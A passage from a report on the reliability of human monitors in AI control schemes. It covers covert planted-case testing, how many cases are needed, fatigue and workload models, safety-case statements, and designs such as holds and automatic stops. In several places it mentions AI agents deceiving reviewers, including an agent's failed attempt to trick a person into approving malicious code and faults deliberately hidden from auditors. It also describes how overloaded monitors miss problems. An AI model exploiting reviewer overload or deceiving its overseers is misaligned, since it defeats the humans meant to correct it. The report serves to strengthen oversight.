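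Very few people should know when tests will happen, and the desk's manager shouldn't be one of them. No one whose bonus or contract depends on the result should help design the test. The TSA's headquarters inspectors follow practices worth copying. They tell an airport's security director only immediately before a test, test different checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because word spreads. They also exclude results from screeners who have seen the same item before, under rules written in advance. A monitoring desk's testers could also write down the results they expect and keep a list of everyone who knows the plan, which would make a leak easier to notice and trace.

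One person who knows about the test has to be on call while it runs, to stop responders from shutting down real work because of a planted alert. That person should step in only after the monitor's decision has been recorded.

### Consent and fair treatment

A company can tell monitors that it tests them without revealing when. The European screeners knew that the software was measuring them, but not which bag would come next. When a company hires monitors, it could tell them that it plants cases, who sees the results and what happens after a miss. It could also discuss these rules with staff before the first test. If outside researchers want to publish the results, they should ask monitors separately for permission to use their data. Some may refuse, and the published figures would then cover only those who agreed.

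Punishing individual misses would be unfair and would give people a reason to share answers. If each monitor receives 15 harmful planted cases, someone who catches 90% in the long run has an 18% chance of scoring 80% or lower, while someone who catches only 70% has a 13% chance of scoring above 80%. US law requires screeners who fail a covert test to retrain before they resume the task they failed. That makes sense for a serious error, but a desk with few staff could have to leave a seat empty because one person had bad luck. Discussing the missed case privately soon afterwards is a better default.

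### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose that monitors catch all of 60 harmful planted cases. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%, since people who miss 5% of problems would have a 4.6% chance of such a perfect run. With n cases and no misses, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

A handy approximation is 3 ÷ n. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, a desk needs 299 planted cases without a single miss. To rule out one above 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If monitors miss some of the cases, the upper limit rises quickly:

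| Misses in 60 planted cases | Observed miss rate | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 18.8% |

Each condition needs its own sample. If testers spread the 60 cases evenly over quiet days, busy days, quiet nights and busy nights, each gets 15. Monitors who catch all 15 problems on busy nights could still have a miss rate of 18% under those conditions. Lowering that upper limit to 5% in all four conditions takes 240 cases, or 60 each. Comparing conditions takes even more. For an 80% chance of detecting that monitors miss 20% of problems at night and 10% by day, testers need about 200 night cases and 200 day cases.

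Planting many test cases at once makes harmful cases unrealistically common. If the million runs in the earlier example take a week, the desk receives 1,009 alerts, 9 of them real. Planting all 240 cases in one week would raise the share of harmful cases from 0.9% to 20%, and the test would no longer measure how people handle rare problems. Planting 10 a week would bring the share to 1.9%, still double the normal level, and the test would take 24 weeks. A team of 16 would see only 15 planted cases each. If a monitoring desk needed 100 per person for a reliability of 0.7, as the airport did, collecting them would take about three years, so a desk of this size can measure the team's performance but can't reliably rank its members.

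The formula also assumes that misses are independent and that the planted cases resemble the real ones. If one monitor handles most of the night cases, the night result mostly reflects that person's performance. If 60 cases are variations on five stories, monitors who recognize the stories will do well on all the cases, and the test will provide much less information than 60 distinct cases would. Testers should therefore write new cases regularly, spread them across monitors and report the results separately for each kind of problem, even when the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

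## What realistic monitors change in control assumptions

Planted cases let an organization estimate how often its monitors catch a problem. That estimate can replace the usual assumption in AI control research that the reviewer is perfect. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that if audit accuracy depends on the auditors' skill, a scheme can become less safe even while its automated monitor and audit budget stay the same.

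### Four steps instead of one

A monitoring desk stops a harmful run only if the automated monitor flags it, a person opens the alert in time, that person recognizes the problem, and somebody acts on it. If each probability covers only the cases that got through the previous steps, multiplying them gives the share of harmful runs that the desk stops:

share stopped = P(flagged) × P(reached in time) × P(recognized) × P(acted on)

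Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 90%, 80%, 70% and 90%, none of which looks alarming by itself. The desk then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%, of harmful runs. With a perfect human monitor, the last three probabilities are 100% and the desk stops 90%. Of the 10 harmful runs in the million-run example, the desk would stop an average of 9 with a perfect monitor, but only about 4.5 with the probabilities assumed here.

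The third probability is the hardest to guess. The security analysts at the European center judged 83% of their cases correctly, which would make the desk's total 54%. Shenoy's auditors had a hit rate of 51% at their stricter threshold, which would make the total 33%. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would make it 9%. These people did very different work, so the range mainly shows that a scheme's designers can assume little without testing their own monitors.

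How much a 45% stop rate weakens control depends on what people do after the first stop. If the desk treats 10 independent harmful runs as separate cases, its chance of stopping all 10 is below 0.1%, compared with 35% for a desk with perfect humans. If the first stop instead leads people to halt and inspect every similar run, the desk has to succeed only once, and its chance of doing so is 99.8%, though runs that finished before the first stop may still have done harm.

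### Which step is cheapest to improve

Improving the weakest step adds the most, but it may also cost the most. The table shows what would happen in the example if one step never failed and the others stayed the same:

| Step made perfect | Share stopped | A way to improve it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | A better automated monitor | Development work |
| Reached in time | 57% | Pause flagged runs until someone has looked | Delays to harmless work |
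| Recognized | 65% | A second reviewer, or more time per case | At least five people per extra seat |
| Acted on | 50% | A written rule that lets the reviewer stop a run | More unnecessary stops |

Better recognition offers the largest gain, but giving auditors more time may not achieve it. Shenoy and colleagues asked their auditors for a verdict after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The probability that a corrupted project drew more suspicion than an honest one rose from 51% to 56% and then 59%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Adding a second auditor helped more. On a score that gave half credit for partly identifying a fault, a single auditor averaged 22%, while the better of two auditors' answers for each fault averaged 34%. This assumes that somebody can tell which answer is right, and it doubles the labor.

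Pausing flagged runs is probably the cheapest large improvement. It needs no extra staff, and it brings the second probability close to 100% if the pause takes effect before the harm. If a clear rule also made people act on every problem they recognized, the desk would stop 63% of harmful runs, even if nobody got better at spotting them. A rule alone rarely achieves that much, as the Australian hospitals found with their emergency teams.

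### Why the steps affect one another

Changing one step usually changes others. If the automated monitor flags runs on weaker evidence, it catches more harmful ones but also sends people more harmless ones. The queue grows, so reviewers reach fewer cases in time, and they may recognize fewer problems because they are rushed and nearly every alert is false. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Automated monitor's threshold | Flagged | Reached in time | Recognized | Acted on | Share stopped |
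|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 65% | 60% | 90% | 34% |
| As before | 90% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| Higher | 85% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 55% |

A team that judged its automated monitor only by the first column would choose the lower threshold and get the worst result. The ranking depends on how steeply the values in the middle columns fall, and the lower threshold might work best for a desk with spare capacity.

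Working conditions can also affect several steps at once. Suppose half of the harmful runs happen by day, when the last three probabilities are 95%, 85% and 95%, and half at night, when they are 65%, 55% and 85%. The averages are the same 80%, 70% and 90% as before. But the desk stops 69% of harmful runs by day and only 27% at night, a difference that a single figure for the whole desk would hide.

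### Models in which accuracy depends on workload

A few researchers have built this dependence into their models. Most of them work on "learning to defer", in which software decides whether to answer each case itself or hand it to a person. Research in this field has usually treated the person's accuracy as constant.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a curve that rises while the person warms up and then falls. With n for the number of cases the person has handled in the session:

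warming up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²

tiring: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ [1 + e^(k(n − n₂))]

Here n₁ is the case at which accuracy peaks, n₂ is the case around which it falls fastest, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% a twentieth of the way through the session, and later sinks toward 70%. The model assumes the person recovers only between sessions, so it can't be used to plan breaks.

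The software counts the cases a person has handled and learns when to stop giving them more. In tests with simulated people on four sets of images, it scored roughly 1 to 3 points higher than earlier methods on a combined measure of accuracy. In a test where the person stayed accurate throughout, splitting the work between person and software had no clear benefit over leaving it all to one of them.

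The paper's section on "real-world human studies" involved no new participants. Zhang and colleagues took a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to images of colon tissue. Their software still did better than the competing methods. This shows that the method can handle a decline of that shape, but not that human monitors' accuracy declines that way. The much larger English study of mammogram readers found no significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases.

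Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, come closer to real behavior. In a set of image labels from online workers, they found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second half of a session. They trained software on the accuracy curves of three workers, then replayed those workers' actual answers. Overall accuracy was 3.8 points higher than with a system that ignored time for one worker and 1.8 points higher for another, while the 0.8-point gain for the third could be chance. The results reveal little about the typical person because the workers were selected for their decline, and labeling small photographs is much simpler than reading an agent's log.

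One result matters for monitoring desks, where people seldom learn whether they were right. Withholding all feedback about the worker's accuracy lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the software had already learned when in a session accuracy tends to fall. Feedback helped more when the worker departed from the usual pattern.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies a fatigue model to the oversight of AI agents. A language model, helped by fixed rules, scored the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, each further review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reached that minimum at the 65th review.

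| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person to check everything was therefore worse than letting some actions through unchecked. Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed and that the result follows from it. Turan labeled all 125 actions alone. About two-thirds of them were dangerous, so the test doesn't resemble a monitoring job where real problems are rare. The assumed decline is far steeper than any decline in the studies of mammogram readers or baggage screeners. It looks more like the drop among Anthropic's testers, but reviewing wasn't their main job.

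The conclusion also holds for a less steep curve. Suppose the 50 most suspicious alerts of a shift contain 8 real problems and the next 50 contain 1. A monitor who reads only the first 50 and recognizes 70% of the problems catches 5.6. A monitor who reads all 100 has to recognize at least 62% to do as well (5.6 ÷ 9), so the extra alerts do harm if the longer queue lowers the hit rate by more than 8 points. If the second 50 alerts contained as many problems as the first, the hit rate could fall by half before reading them became a mistake. A desk can check which case applies by comparing hit rates on planted cases during short and long queues.

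### What a safety argument should state about people

Developers sometimes write a safety case, a document arguing that an AI system is safe enough. Human oversight can be a weak point in that argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outside reviewers who built a counterargument around "unjustified reliance on human oversight". They argued that AI systems may produce more than people can review, and that alert fatigue, time pressure and too much trust in automation make human monitors less reliable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a monitor is present but has no practical capacity for independent judgment. It calls for tests of what monitors can do in practice.

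A sentence such as "trained staff review all serious alerts" can't be tested. The following invented statements could be:

| Subject | A statement that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Seats and hours | Two seats at all hours, with 13 people; both were filled for 97% of last quarter |
| Load per reviewer | At most 16 alerts in an 8-hour shift; above that, low-priority agents pause |
| Response time | Reviewers opened 95% of severe alerts within 15 minutes, counting nights and weekends |
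| Hit rate by condition | On busy nights, reviewers caught 54 of 60 planted problems, so they may miss up to 19% |
| Authority to stop | Any reviewer can stop any run alone; reviewers did so in 19 of the 20 cases that met the written criteria |

The first three statements concern whether people reach a case in time, the fourth whether they recognize it, and the last whether they act on it. The argument should also give the false alarm rate.

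*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests ways to keep such figures current. An organization would track how long cases wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each case, and how often they escalate or overrule. It would also give reviewers old cases with ample time and compare those decisions with the ones made under normal load. The difference shows how much the workload worsens their decisions, separately from what they would have missed anyway.

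Authority is harder to quantify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) borrows four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to change what happens, see the relevant evidence beforehand, be free to decide without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and intend to do the job. Nobody has shown that meeting all four is enough, but each is easy to check by following a real case from alert to outcome. Jarmak's own approval queue failed such a check because scripts ran without waiting for a person when some components were missing.

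### Four designs compared

Designers can allow for human monitors' limits by limiting each person's workload, selecting alerts more carefully, holding risky actions until someone has reviewed them, or having software block such actions.

| Design | Steps it helps | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load caps | Reached in time, recognized | Slower agents or more staff | Expert advice and a mathematical model |
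| Fewer, better-chosen alerts | Reached in time, recognized | Development work, and some problems that nobody sees | An experiment, plus field data from security centers |
| Holding risky actions | Reached in time | Harmless work waits | Mostly arithmetic |
| Automatic stops | Replaces all three human steps | Unnecessary stops | Tests by developers |

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the organization would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The cap forces someone to choose between speed and careful review, a choice reviewers would otherwise make by skimming. It resembles the alarm limits at industrial plants, but no one has tested it on a monitoring desk.

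Adding reviewers may not work for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models AI output as growing by a steady percentage while review capacity grows by a fixed amount. Suppose a desk receives 8 units of work a week, can review 10, and adds capacity for 10 more each year. If the load doubles every year, the desk will be overloaded in just under two years. Starting with twice the capacity would delay this by about eight months, while slowing the load's growth to 50% a year would delay it by about three years. In the paper's simulations, combining a limit on submissions with a "cost score" delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. This advantage disappeared if the score's effect wore off within about six years. The growth rates are assumptions. A company that controls its own agents can also limit their number more easily than a journal can limit submissions.

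The strongest evidence is for choosing alerts better. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending people only selected cases, instead of having them review everything, raised the hit rate by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used staged misbehavior, so the gain may not carry over to real monitoring work. At a 1% false alarm rate, a million harmless actions would still produce 10,000 false alarms, ten times as many as in the million-run example.

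Holding an action for review makes most sense when nobody could undo it. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports that Tony Garcia, who runs information security at the technology company Infineo, uses this test to decide which actions need a person's approval. The delay is modest if the desk has enough staff. With three reviewers in the million-run example, an alert waits 9 minutes on average and takes 20 to review, so the 1,000 harmless runs lose about 480 hours in total each week. If the desk closes for the weekend, a run that pauses on Friday evening waits until Monday.

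Held work also puts pressure on reviewers, because colleagues are waiting for it. Jarmak cites a 2024 study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from trusting an AI more severe but not more frequent. The desk needs to decide in advance whether an alert pauses one action, the whole run or every similar agent. It also needs to make sure an old approval can't release an action that has since changed.

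Automatic stops suit violations that software can identify with certainty, such as forbidden internet access. In the illustrative chain, if software alone stopped a third of the harmful runs it flagged, the share stopped would rise from 45% to 60%. A mistaken stop does more harm than a mistaken hold, since the stopped run may lose its work. Automatic stops can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Jarmak's automatic checks stopped enforcing its rule because a program it depended on was missing, so a desk should test its automatic stops as regularly as it tests its people.

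A reasonable order is to set up automatic stops for the few unmistakable violations, then holds on irreversible actions, then limits on monitors' workload for everything else. Better alert selection takes longer to build but reduces the drawbacks of both the holds and the workload limits.

### When the perfect reviewer is a harmless simplification

Comparisons between control schemes often remain valid even when researchers assume perfect auditors. If two schemes send people the same number and kind of alerts, imperfect monitors reduce the performance of both by about the same proportion. With the other probabilities from the example, a scheme that flags 90% of harmful runs stops 45% of them and one that flags 80% stops 40%, so the first scheme is still better.

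Human error can change which of two monitoring schemes is better if their workloads differ. Suppose one scheme flags 95% of harmful runs and sends 1,000 alerts a week, while another flags 85% and sends 100. If people handled every alert correctly, the first would be better. But if they deal correctly with 60% of the flagged harmful runs under the heavy load and 80% under the light one, the first scheme stops 57% of harmful runs and the second stops 68%. Researchers could keep the assumption of perfect humans and guard against this problem by reporting the number of alerts and repeating the calculation with a few lower human success rates.

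### If AI takes over most of the review

AI models may soon make the accuracy of human reviewers less important. Shenoy and colleagues gave the same research projects to AI models without letting them run experiments. On the score that gives half credit for partly identified faults, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 37% and GPT-6 Astra 33%, compared with 22% for people with AI assistance. Both models were also better at telling corrupted projects from honest ones, at about 73% and 74% compared with 59%. The study covered only ten research questions, so the differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with Anthropic's test, in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

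This is a good reason to let AI do the first review, and probably the second. But even the best model missed most of the faults, and people and models found partly different ones. People still decide what to do about a confirmed problem, too. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff understood the alert but let the run continue.

Relying on AI review can also leave people less able to step in when it fails. Gan and Gan model this with signal detection theory, treating the evidence from people and from an automated checker as separate sources that add up:

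d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

In one simulation, the baseline contributes 0.25 to detection ability, human skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. At a false alarm rate of 5%, people and the checker together detect 91% of errors, and people alone detect 50%. With a much better checker, which contributes 16, the organization gains less from practice and drops it entirely, and human skill falls to 0.48. Detection rises to 99% while the checker works but drops to 21.5% when it first fails. The better checker still lowers the organization's expected costs, so this result isn't an argument against using it.

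These results come from a model, and the fall in skill could be smaller in practice. They still suggest adding a line to the safety argument about what happens when the automated monitor is down. Retraining human monitors at that point would be too late, because training takes time to work. If they lose 10% of their skill each month without practice and new training takes four months to have an effect, they need to start 37% above the required level to stay above it until then. US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, and those who fall short must do 40 supervised hours before they return.

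An organization can also respond by stopping more of the AI's work. In the simulation with the best checker, accepting a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during the failure raises detection from 21.5% to 51%. Suspending risky work until the checker is back removes most of the need for human skill, if the company can tolerate the interruption.

### Overload and deception

Garcia told TechTarget that overload will be a bigger threat to ordinary organizations than AI systems that deliberately deceive their reviewers. His company's coding agents can produce dozens of changes a day for people to approve, and he expects reviewers who find 99% of them harmless to approve the rest without checking them carefully. He also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried and failed to trick a person into approving malicious code. His view reflects one practitioner's experience,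 but Anthropic's testing partly supports it, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though nobody had disguised them.

Other evidence suggests that relieving overload wouldn't be enough. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had no queue, yet they struggled to find faults that a skilled person had deliberately hidden. Shorter queues would help monitors reach such cases in time but might do little to help them recognize the faults.

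The balance therefore depends on what the agents do and how capable they are. A company whose agents make many routine changes should probably deal with overload first, because the remedies are known and also help against deception by giving reviewers time to look. A developer that uses AI for safety research can't count on those remedies, and needs evidence that rested, unhurried reviewers can find well-hidden faults. If they can't, the developer has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on a person noticing a fault, such as restricting what the agents can do or having someone independently repeat the most important experiments.
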